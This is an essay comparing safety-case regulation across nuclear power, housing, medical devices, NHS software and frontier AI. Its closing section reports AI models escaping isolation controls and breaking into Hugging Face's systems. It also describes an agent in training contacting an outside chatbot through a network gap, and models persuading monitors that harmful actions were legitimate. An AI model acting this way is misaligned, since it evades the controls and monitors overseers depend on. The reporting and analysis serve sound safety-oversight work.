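The ALARP test should limit this. Suppose a filter would spare each of 10,000 neighbours 0.02 millisieverts a year for 60 years. That is 12 sieverts in total, which at 5% per sievert would prevent 0.6 deaths. Using the £1 million per death that HSE used offshore in 2006, the benefit is £600,000. Even with a multiplier of ten for gross disproportion, the company could refuse to pay more than £6 million. (Estimates of deaths from such small doses are very uncertain.)

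So the law already lets a company refuse a £50 million filter of this kind, but the company has to justify the refusal. Fingleton found that nuclear companies rarely calculate the costs and benefits of a safety measure, and often expect an argument with the regulator to take more effort than adding the measure. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility.

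### A 230-metre ramp and a question nobody asked

The review's most striking example concerns the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design that Hitachi-GE submitted for generic design assessment. In this voluntary process, British regulators examine a reactor design before a company commits to a site. Its pool for used fuel was on the same deck from which workers operate the reactor, as is standard for this type.

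According to Fingleton, some inspectors objected because the arrangement did not meet a 30 cm lifting limit used at Sizewell B, Britain's newest working reactor. They treated that limit as good practice even though the two designs were fundamentally different. The alternatives discussed included two lifting systems, a major redesign of the building and a ramp. One version of the ramp needed a 230-metre structure, which would have meant redesigning the whole site. Some alternatives would have increased risk.

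The regulators eventually accepted the original design, so a count of refusals would not include this case, even though Hitachi-GE had spent significant time and money answering the objection. Fingleton doesn't say how much, or give the inspectors' side. These inspectors relied too heavily on an earlier decision about a different kind of reactor, whereas the railway's panels ignored their earlier decisions.

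During the same assessment, the designers also added high-efficiency air filters, which raised the cost but brought almost no benefit. The filters reduced exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that is the limit for the public, they cut a neighbour's yearly risk of death by about one in 200 million.

Expecting the regulator to object can be enough to stop an innovation. One company told the taskforce that it had decided against building with factory-made modules, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like the change. The regulator said nobody had asked it about the change. Theory predicts this shift towards familiar designs, which doesn't appear in the regulator's records. But the company's explanation would also be convenient if the company was itself reluctant to change.

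### Who changed the design of Hinkley Point C?

A better-documented example is Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station that the French company EDF is building in Somerset. Its reactors are a version of the EPR, which EDF was already building at Flamanville in France. In January 2024 EDF's project company said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, which required 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

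ONR (2024) investigated its own part in these changes and could not trace most of them.

| Stage | Design changes |
|---|---|
| Generic design assessment, to 2012 | 82 |
| Basic design, 2014–2018 | About 5,000 |
| Detailed design, from 2019 | About 2,000 |
| Detailed-design changes with a significant effect on safety, cost or schedule | 7%, or about 140 |

ONR attributed many of the changes to lessons from other EPR projects, site conditions, or other regulators' requirements. It estimated that building changes agreed during the design assessment had increased the amount of concrete and steel by less than 5%. EDF couldn't provide a breakdown of the 5,000 basic-design changes, so neither side's account can be fully checked.

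The number of changes is a poor measure of cost, because one change can cause many others. The original design relied on two computer-based control systems developed by the same company, so a single software fault might have disabled both. ONR suggested a backup that used no software, and EDF adopted the idea. According to Fingleton, the backup needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor. The equipment also needed more cooling, and two of the buildings that house safety systems each gained a floor. Designing the backup took more than ten years, and the changes added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost.

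Fingleton attributes this to a British requirement that France did not share. ONR's account gives that argument less support, because the Finnish and French regulators had raised the same problem and all three issued a joint statement about it. Finland's EPR already had a backup without software. France accepted a different solution because Flamanville's design was further advanced. ONR adds that the backup protects against cyberattacks, a benefit that has become more important since the assessment.

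Other changes also look less specific to Britain than the review suggests. ONR questioned the fibrous insulation around the reactor because loose fibres could block the flow of cooling water after an accident. EDF eventually replaced most of it with metal insulation, and the next French version of the EPR will also use metal.

ONR was defending its own record and EDF was explaining an expensive project, but they agree on the sequence of events for the main changes. EDF and its partner AREVA proposed or discussed nearly all of them with ONR by 2012, years before construction. Early assessment therefore spared EDF the late surprises that train builders faced, but not the cost of the changes. ONR accepts that the work was harder than EDF and AREVA had expected.

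EDF and AREVA never argued that any of these changes was grossly disproportionate, even as the costs became clearer. They may have thought that the changes were worthwhile or that arguing would take too long. Fingleton's account of companies that don't push back would explain the second possibility, but we can't tell from ONR's record which is right.

### Other reasons nuclear plants are expensive

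Hinkley Point C costs tens of billions of pounds, so a change costing hundreds of millions accounts for only a few percent of the total. Delay can cost far more. A company that has spent £10 billion and pays 7% interest on it loses £700 million for each year its plant is unfinished, whether the cause is a regulator, a late supplier or a faulty weld. Fingleton also notes that several British projects collapsed early and that others struggled to find financing.

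Britain had also lost much of its experience of building nuclear plants. Sizewell B started up in 1995, and work on the ground at Hinkley Point C began 22 years later. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) says that in the meantime most of the skilled workforce retired, changed industries or moved abroad. Hinkley Point C therefore bore the costs of retraining workers and rebuilding a supply chain, which a series of identical plants would have shared. Fingleton recommends building such a series. A safety-case regime could make this easier if the regulator accepted the same arguments for each plant, or harder if each new plant had to improve on the last.

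Nuclear projects abroad have been just as notorious for high costs and delays. Fingleton cites Olkiluoto in Finland, Flamanville in France and Vogtle in the United States, and attributes their troubles to technical complexity, divided responsibility and rigid processes. American nuclear regulation has traditionally been prescriptive, so nuclear plants can run late and over budget without British-style safety cases. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have built plants more quickly and cheaply, which suggests that some of the cost is avoidable but doesn't show which part.

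Britain's own history supports the same conclusion. It built 21 reactors in just under a decade during the late 1950s and the 1960s, and the licensing regime began partway through, so the duty to make a safety case was evidently compatible with fast building at the time. Regulators and companies now expect a safety case to contain much more than they did then, and Fingleton mainly criticises that growth.

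The review's testimony is good evidence that these problems exist. An engineer can explain why a company dropped an idea before the regulator saw it, which no official statistic would record. But this testimony, like that of the defence inquiries, can't show how common such decisions are or what share of the cost they explain. A random sample of EDF's 7,000 changes, listing the reason for each, its cost and the risk it removed, would be better evidence.

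The Fingleton review also praises the aviation, drug, and oil and gas industries for bringing new products to market quickly despite strict safety rules. This weakens the argument against safety cases in general, because British offshore oil and gas has had compulsory safety cases for more than 30 years.

### What the government and the regulator did next

The government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations in November 2025 and published its detailed response in March 2026. It promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, if Parliament passed the necessary laws in time. A new Nuclear Commission would settle disputes between regulators, and ONR would coordinate the regulators on major projects until then. Safety cases would become concise, practical documents that companies owned and understood, instead of ones that consultants wrote to satisfy regulators.

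The government was more cautious about changing the required level of safety. It called the 0.02 millisievert target overly conservative and asked an expert panel to advise on acceptable risk, but kept the legal dose limits. Fingleton had wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with simple proportionality, which would let companies refuse more safety measures. The government said only that it would define gross disproportion in law, after consulting on how to maintain protection for workers and the public.

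It also plans to give ONR a legal objective to support economic growth, climate goals and national security. This could help inspectors consider the harm caused by delay, which the railway's panels had largely ignored. But it could also weaken the independence that makes a regulator's acceptance worth having. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, asks how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence.

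In June 2026, ONR replaced two guides on safety cases with a single guide for inspectors, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*. ONR said it had removed unnecessary detail and duplication without lowering safety standards. In July it began consulting on its broader assessment principles, with a final version due in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

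ONR also published a policy explaining that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. This addresses Fingleton's complaint, although the law already left companies free to depart from such practice and many didn't. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only ten of the 47 recommendations by late September. Some of the promised work on defining risk was more than 90 days late.

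In November the heads of nuclear companies and regulators sent the Chancellor a joint reply about excessive caution, according to nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026). They agreed that the industry's approach to regulation had to change. It is too early to tell whether any of this has made a reactor cheaper or quicker to build. An early sign of progress would be companies proposing more alternatives to established practice and ONR accepting them.

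### Whether other industries have the same problem

In June 2026 the Hazards Forum, a British body concerned with major hazards, brought together about 30 senior practitioners from several industries and their regulators to discuss whether Fingleton's diagnosis applied more widely. The Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports that none of them argued for less regulation. But they said that new requirements were being added while old ones stayed in place, and that the work of demonstrating safety was becoming less connected to the work of achieving it.

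They also recognised that operators were reluctant to challenge regulators. Some operators who asked what the law required were told that only a court could decide. Inspectors could disagree about the same installation. Since the company alone bore the consequences of a wrong guess, doing more than the law required could be sensible.

Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, even though operators no longer have to resubmit them every three years. Very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. One remedy is to write for different readers. Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, presents its safety evidence at three levels of detail for three audiences.

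A meeting of 30 invited people can't show how common these problems are, but it makes it less likely that the problems come only from features peculiar to nuclear power, such as public fear of radiation. The participants also included regulators, who had less reason than companies to exaggerate the burden.

### High-rise housing

High-rise housing also has a recent safety-case duty, but its well-known delays come mainly from a different approval. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022 after a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. In England, the Act's stricter rules cover residential buildings at least 18 metres tall or with at least seven storeys. Whoever is responsible for an occupied building must manage the risks of fire spreading and of structural collapse, and explain how in a safety case report. Residents normally stay in their homes while the Building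 Safety Regulator assesses the building, so this duty does not hold up construction.

Before building a new tower, a developer needs separate approval, known as "gateway two". The developer has to show that the detailed plans comply with building regulations, but does not submit a safety case report, which is for occupied buildings. The regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many decisions took more than twice as long. Developers complained that the regulator had too few specialists, while the regulator said that many applications lacked essential information. In June 2025 the government announced more staff, a faster process and plans to move the regulator out of HSE.

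These delays are evidence about the regulator's capacity, not about safety cases. Even a small shortage of assessors can cause a long wait. If ten applications arrive each week and the regulator can decide only eight, 104 are waiting after a year. The next applicant then waits 13 weeks for its assessment to start, even though each assessment takes no longer than before. A legal deadline doesn't shorten that queue unless the regulator also gets more assessors, better applications or fewer applications.

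## Statistical studies of medical device approval

Most medical devices need a regulator's approval but no safety case. They nevertheless provide the strongest statistical evidence on how approval affects innovation, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees thousands of device types and has relaxed the rules for some but not others. Economists can use the types whose rules stayed the same to estimate what would have happened to the others without the change. Their results concern pre-market approval in general rather than safety cases specifically. Among American devices, infusion pumps come closest to requiring a safety case.

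FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For most Class I devices, the company only has to register its factory. For a Class II device, such as most infusion pumps, the company usually files a "510(k)" application to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, in which meeting FDA's requirements cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. The Class II process also delayed sales by an average of ten months.

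### Why FDA asked for assurance cases

American hospitals and other healthcare providers had more than two million infusion pumps in 2006. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, and manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). Fourteen of the recalls were in the most serious category, for faults with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The adverse event reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010).

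A report doesn't prove that the pump was at fault, since staff also make mistakes, but FDA blamed many of the problems on poor design. One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, which could turn a dose of 10 into 100. Other pumps didn't make clear whether staff should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.

FDA had been dealing with pump faults case by case, but the same faults kept recurring. In April 2010 it published draft guidance for all pump makers and said it intended to make the recommendations binding. The final version, published in December 2014, was still only guidance, and FDA wrote in it that "should" means recommended, not required. FDA had accepted most of the comments on its draft, according to the Federal Register (2014). It also seemed to have softened its demand for clinical studies, according to The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance*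 (2014).

The guidance asks manufacturers to submit a "safety assurance case", another name for a safety case, with each application. A company might claim that a faulty key can't cause a tenfold overdose, offer tests of the keypad as evidence, and argue that those tests cover the ways the key could fail. FDA asks for a separate argument that the company's search for hazards was complete. It supplies eight tables of possible hazards and their causes, and its reviewers check the company's arguments against reports on pumps already in use.

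The guidance isn't binding, but a company can't sell a new pump until FDA clears it, and one that ignores the guidance has to persuade FDA to accept another approach. FDA also expects most changes to existing pumps to need a new clearance. If the pump has no assurance case, the company should write one, even if it has changed only part of the design. British nuclear companies treated their regulator's guidance as a list of requirements for much the same reason.

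The FDA compares a new pump with an existing one instead of applying the ALARP test. Some European countries did the same with trains. In both cases, approval is quicker, but manufacturers have less reason to improve their products.

### What an assurance case costs

Before issuing the final guidance, FDA had to estimate how much work the guidance would create. Its estimate was 112 hours per assurance case, which two commenters thought was far too low. The table converts their estimates to dollars at FDA's rate of $65 an hour, assuming 160 working hours in a month.

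| Estimate | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 112 hours | $7,280 |
| A commenter, for an experienced manufacturer | 560 hours | $36,400 |
| Average in an informal survey of manufacturers | 12.83 months | About $133,000 |
| Highest answer in that survey | 36 months | About $374,000 |

FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) defended the agency's lower figure by arguing that most of the work is finding and controlling hazards, which other rules already required, so it counted only what the assurance case added. That is reasonable for companies that had been following those rules properly, but FDA's own account of the recalls suggests that some hadn't been. For them, the assurance case could mean doing work they had previously skipped.

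The highest estimate of the cost of writing an assurance case is only 1.6% of the $24 million that companies reported spending on FDA's requirements for a Class II device. That cost is therefore unlikely to keep many pumps off the market, though it would be a greater burden for a small company. FDA expected about a quarter of the companies submitting assurance cases to be small businesses. Delay or refusal could cost much more. FDA didn't expect assurance cases to make reviews exceed their time limits, and it had no plans to hire more reviewers for them.

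Testing FDA's forecast would require comparing the number of new pumps and the review times before and after 2010. The agency's public database lists when it received and decided each application, so a researcher could make this comparison, ideally with a similar type of device that had no such guidance as a control. Recalls would be harder to interpret, because FDA paid more attention to pumps after 2010 and might have found more faults even if the pumps were getting safer.

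### The Alaris pump

The best-known delay involved Alaris, a pump that the American company Becton Dickinson (BD) acquired with CareFusion in 2015. BD determined in 2016 that changes to the pump's software required regulatory clearance, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Becton Dickinson to Pay $175 Million for Misleading Investors* (2024). It kept selling the pump without that clearance and didn't tell investors about the risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Becton Dickinson to Pay $175 Million to Settle SEC Probe* (2024). Alaris brought in about 10% of the company's profits in 2019. BD paid the $175 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

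In 2020, after a string of recalls, FDA required BD to apply for a new clearance for its pump (MedTech Dive). BD stopped distributing new pumps except where medically necessary. It applied on 23 April 2021, and FDA cleared the pump 27 months later, on 21 July 2023 (FDA 2023).

FDA's guidance called for an assurance case with an application like this one, but these dates don't show how much of the 27 months it accounted for. The application was also unusually broad. It covered several kinds of pump, updated their cybersecurity and addressed open recalls, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *BD Alaris System is submitted for FDA 510(k) premarket notification* (2021). BD would have needed the clearance even if FDA had never asked for assurance cases, because any significant change to a Class II device may require one. The lost sales are therefore mainly evidence about the effects of pre-market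 approval and of BD letting its clearance fall out of date.

Hospitals also had to wait for repairs. BD (2023) said the clearance allowed it to repair existing pumps as well as sell new ones. Some pumps with known problems therefore stayed in use while the FDA reviewed the improved version.

BD said in 2020 that hospitals used Alaris for 70% of patients on infusion pumps. A regulator can't easily ban a product that most hospitals depend on, which may be why FDA allowed the exception for medical necessity. We can't blame assurance cases for this concentration without knowing BD's share before 2010. FDA put the number of registered pump makers at 46 in 2014, but one of them could still have had most of the sales.

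FDA has continued to clear pumps from other large manufacturers. It cleared a version of Baxter's SIGMA Spectrum on 28 July 2025, according to the Innolitics medical device database. A researcher would have to track the number of manufacturers and their sales over time to find out whether small companies were leaving the market.

### Why the first device of its kind takes longer

Theory predicts that the first company to apply with a new technology will wait longer for approval, because it has to teach the regulator about it. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern 2014; final version 2017) tested this with FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. It compared the first device of each type with the next one and found that the pioneers waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer. This implies waits of about 28 months for the pioneers and 21 for the followers.

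Pioneers might wait longer for approval because new technology is hard to assess, or because FDA hasn't yet said what evidence it wants. To separate these explanations, Stern used devices, such as defibrillators, that FDA had given a new product code (its label for a type of device). A fairly familiar technology can count as the first of its type under a new code. Stern found that approval times depended little on how novel the technology was, but were shorter once FDA had published guidelines.

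This suggests that regulators can avoid much of the extra delay, and experience in the drug industry supports that view. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that early entrants have had an advantage in getting drugs approved, and that Stern pointed out that drugs are a fairly uniform group of products that FDA has regulated for decades. The result also fits the British railway, where builders faced panels without clear criteria. If it holds for pumps, FDA's guidance could have shortened some reviews by identifying the hazards companies should address, even though it also gave them another document to write.

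A regulator usually has to learn about a technology before it can write good guidelines for it. Some of the time saved after guidelines are published may come from that experience, so publishing them earlier might help less than Stern's result suggests. The study also covers only devices that FDA approved. If the longer wait led some companies to give up, the 7.2-month figure would understate the harm.

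Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, which appears to describe an earlier draft, reports that the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers. This would be expected if a longer review costs small companies more. But small companies might also be rare among pioneers because they can't afford the research, whatever the rules.

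### What happened when FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers studied how patents, new companies and safety changed after the FDA moved types of device to a lower class. Some moved from Class III to Class II, which usually replaced full approval with the lighter 510(k) process. Others moved from Class II to Class I and no longer needed FDA clearance before sale.

Counting patents before and after the change wouldn't be enough, because patenting was rising for many devices. Rogers therefore subtracted the change in similar devices whose class had stayed the same:

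effect = change in reclassified devices − change in comparison devices

Suppose a reclassified device type goes from 8 patents a year to 22, while a comparison type goes from 8 to 10. The estimated effect is 14 − 2 = 12 extra patents a year, a 150% increase over the original 8. This estimate is right only if the two types would have followed the same trend without the reclassification.

Rogers checked this assumption in several ways. The reclassified devices had not been pulling ahead of the comparison devices in the decade before the change. Companies also had difficulty predicting FDA's decisions; the reclassification of contact lenses, for example, took almost ten years. For the moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers left out cases where companies had petitioned for the change, since a company may petition when it already has a product in mind. Patents for those devices jumped in the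 year of the announcement. Rogers also used three comparison groups: devices that FDA reclassified later, devices for similar medical problems, and devices with similar numbers before the change.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies entering | Up 600%, based on FDA applications | Up 72%, based on patents |
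| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

This is the strongest evidence in the record that approval requirements can slow innovation and keep companies out of the market. The 600% increase started from a small base, though. Before the change, an average of 0.1 new companies a year applied to sell each type of device, and the increase raised that to about 0.7. That is still a big difference, from one new company every ten years to roughly two every three years.

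After the move to Class II, inexperienced companies increased their submissions of new devices by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the companies with the most experience of FDA reviews. This fits the prediction that companies which already know the regulator have an advantage, although the inexperienced companies also started from a lower base.

The results for the move to Class II come from only 12 types of device. FDA chose them because it thought lighter rules would keep them safe enough, so the results may not hold for riskier devices. They were also established types, so the study provides little evidence about radically new technology. The immediate jump in applications probably included products that companies had already developed or were selling in Europe. Patents rose more gradually, which is better evidence that companies were doing new research.

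The fall in hospitalisations after the move to Class I is surprising, because those devices no longer needed clearance. Rogers attributes it mainly to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers some legal protection, and losing it gave them a stronger reason to prevent injuries. Consistent with this, safety improved less among small companies, which can escape large claims through bankruptcy, and didn't improve after a 2015 reclassification of devices that had already lost the legal protection. The same relaxation might therefore have a worse effect in a country or industry where victims rarely sue.

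Timing seems to matter too. Rogers estimated that a device must have been around for at least 30 years before moving it to Class II tends to reduce the share of its adverse events that are serious. For the move to Class I, the threshold was 63 years. These are rough estimates, particularly the first, which rests on few types of device. But they suggest that relaxing the rules early, before engineers understand how a product fails, can increase innovation but reduce safety somewhat.

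The size of these effects doesn't carry over to safety cases. By the survey's averages, moving from Class III to Class II saves a company $51 million, mostly because it needs less clinical evidence. The manufacturers' estimates of the cost of an assurance case average about $133,000, less than 0.3% of that saving. A safety-case requirement could have as large an effect as Rogers found only if it forced companies to gather similarly expensive evidence or wait much longer.

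### Newer and riskier devices

Stricter testing seems more worthwhile for riskier devices. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares the markets for heart stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, in the United States and the European Union, where less testing was required. Testing delays a new stent and raises its cost, but doctors learn from it how well the stent works. Grennan and Town fitted a model of this trade-off to data from both markets. They could not distinguish American policy from the policy that would produce the greatest total benefit, and they found that the European Union could gain from more testing.

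This conclusion depends on the model, including how much value it gives to better information. It doesn't contradict Rogers, who studied older and less risky types of device. If both findings are right, a regulator should require a lot of evidence for new, dangerous products and less as it learns how they fail.

The European Union has since tightened its rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports that companies now wait a median of about 19 to 22 months for a certificate after applying. Much of that wait falls before the technical assessment starts or after it ends, so a regulator could shorten it considerably without asking for less evidence. But the figures come from a voluntary industry survey, and some of them are inconsistent. From January 2028, the bodies that assess devices will have to publish their own median times.

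### Health software in England

England explicitly requires safety cases for health software, but hospitals often ignore the requirement. The standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to write a clinical safety case for its product, and DCB0160 requires each hospital or other organisation that uses the product to write another for its own setting. A clinician trained as a clinical safety officer has to oversee the work. Both standards date from 2009.

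*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, published in October 2025, was the first national count of compliance. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 National Health Service (NHS) organisations. Of these, 178 reported a total of 14,747 products in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Some of the 178 could not say which products had safety cases, so the study's percentages come from slightly different groups and don't add up to exactly 100.

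| Safety cases on record | Share of products in use |
|---|---|
| Both the manufacturer's and the user's | 17.3% |
| The manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| The user's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

A missing record doesn't prove that nobody assessed the product. One organisation said it expected suppliers to provide a safety case but didn't record whether they had. Some software also predates the standards. Organisations interpreted the rules very differently, and some hospital trusts reported three products while others reported more than 1,000. Two of the four researchers sell clinical safety services, so they could benefit if hospitals took the standards more seriously. But the organisations supplied the figures themselves and had little reason to make their compliance look worse.

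NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations only have to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although Oskrochi and colleagues call them a legal requirement. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law so that future versions can require compliance, including from software suppliers. Nobody routinely checks or enforces compliance, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, which describes a follow-up study from August 2026.

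A duty that nobody enforces can't slow innovation much. If writing a safety case delays a product by six months, but only 17% of products go through the process, the average delay across all products is about one month. A researcher who didn't know how many companies complied might conclude that safety cases cause little delay, when most companies hadn't written them. Weak enforcement also puts a careful supplier at a disadvantage, because the supplier pays for work that its competitors skip.

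Manufacturers and healthcare providers don't seem to want the duty abolished. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all supported keeping it, though they wanted lighter requirements for less risky products. Participants may be more committed to the standards than people who ignore them. NHS England then held a public consultation on revising the standards, which closed on 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

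Stricter enforcement would quickly run into a shortage of staff. The average hospital trust reported 107 products in use and has the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers. Many officers also have other duties. If each local safety case took 112 hours, the FDA's low estimate for an infusion pump, a trust starting from nothing would need about 12,000 hours, or almost six years at 1,600 hours a year for each full-time officer. Much of the software is probably simpler than a pump and would take less time, but new products would keep arriving. If hospitals had to finish each safety case before using a product, waiting for an officer could delay new software more than preparing the safety case would.

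## What the record implies for frontier AI

English hospitals often lack the safety cases that a national standard requires. Some frontier AI developers, by contrast, write long safety arguments but can release a model without a regulator accepting them. A mandate would require that acceptance before release.

### The proposals

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) set out an early version of the idea. The developer would write a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a model. An independent reviewer would examine it, and the company's board or a regulator would then decide whether to proceed. The model would be presumed unsafe unless the safety case was convincing.

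In their example, the developer has to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model couldn't do such harm even if it tried. The evidence for this "inability argument" includes tests of dangerous abilities and attacks on the model by outside experts. The safety case also allows a margin for improvements to the model after release, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds it.

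Buhl and colleagues offered this as a sketch, not a sufficient safety case. They acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous models. They wanted companies to start writing safety cases voluntarily, and governments to consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

Templates could make safety cases cheaper to prepare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable patterns for common problems, such as a model that keeps changing after release. It also suggests a registry of checked safety cases, which, unlike the secret offshore cases, could help newcomers. But the paper tries out its approach on a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, a much easier subject than a frontier model.

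OpenAI now wants something close to a mandate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It has also proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards at each agreed level of capability before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It did not specify where the first level should be or how a developer would pass.

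These proposals come from a company and aren't bills. Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that several serious proposals on frontier safety were taking shape in Congress, but didn't name one that would make release depend on an accepted safety case.

### What the rules require now

| Rule | Force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Assess a model's risks and report on them to the EU's AI Office |
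| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor |

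None of these duties makes a company wait for anyone to accept a safety case. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest, because a developer that signs it must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. But the developer can release the model without waiting for the office to agree.

The American state laws mostly rely on publication. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to TensorFeed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same revenue threshold for New York. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

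*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have promised under the White House accord to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check.

### OpenAI's internal gates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI has therefore adopted the staged reviews of a safety-case regime, but the decisions are made within the company. Britain's Ministry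 of Defence had a similar arrangement for its Ajax armoured vehicle, and its staff signed the safety case under pressure to deliver.

In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its rules, and in August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

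On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a gap in the settings of its closed network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. A safety case that relied on monitoring would have needed evidence of how quickly the system could detect a problem and how quickly staff could act on a warning. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

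Both incidents happened before any public release. An offshore operator can usually build a platform without endangering many people, so it makes sense for the regulator to decide just before production starts. A frontier model can cause harm while the developer is still training or testing it, so a safety case due at release would have come too late for either incident.

### How outside reviewers judged Anthropic's arguments

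Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has more practice at writing such arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Two longer reports followed in 2026.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of the February report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

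METR agreed only because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. A regulator deciding before release wouldn't have had all of this evidence and would probably have sent the case back, delaying a model that METR considered safe in this respect. The delay might have been short if Anthropic could have quickly supplied better evidence, as offshore companies often did when HSE raised an issue.

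Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a safety case. Its section on misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) divides the argument into eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at hiding what they do. Another is that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. If one of these claims turned out to be wrong, a disaster could still be avoided if the other was right, just as an oil company with two valves could rely on one if the other failed.

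In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards. They also thought that Anthropic's test of how well models hide their actions left out important tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents.

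If METR is right, the safety argument will get weaker as the models improve. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, but that argument fails once the model gains the ability, whereas an oil platform's second valve doesn't usually stop working because the platform produces more oil. When the argument fails, the developer has to show that its safeguards work, which is the part METR found least convincing.

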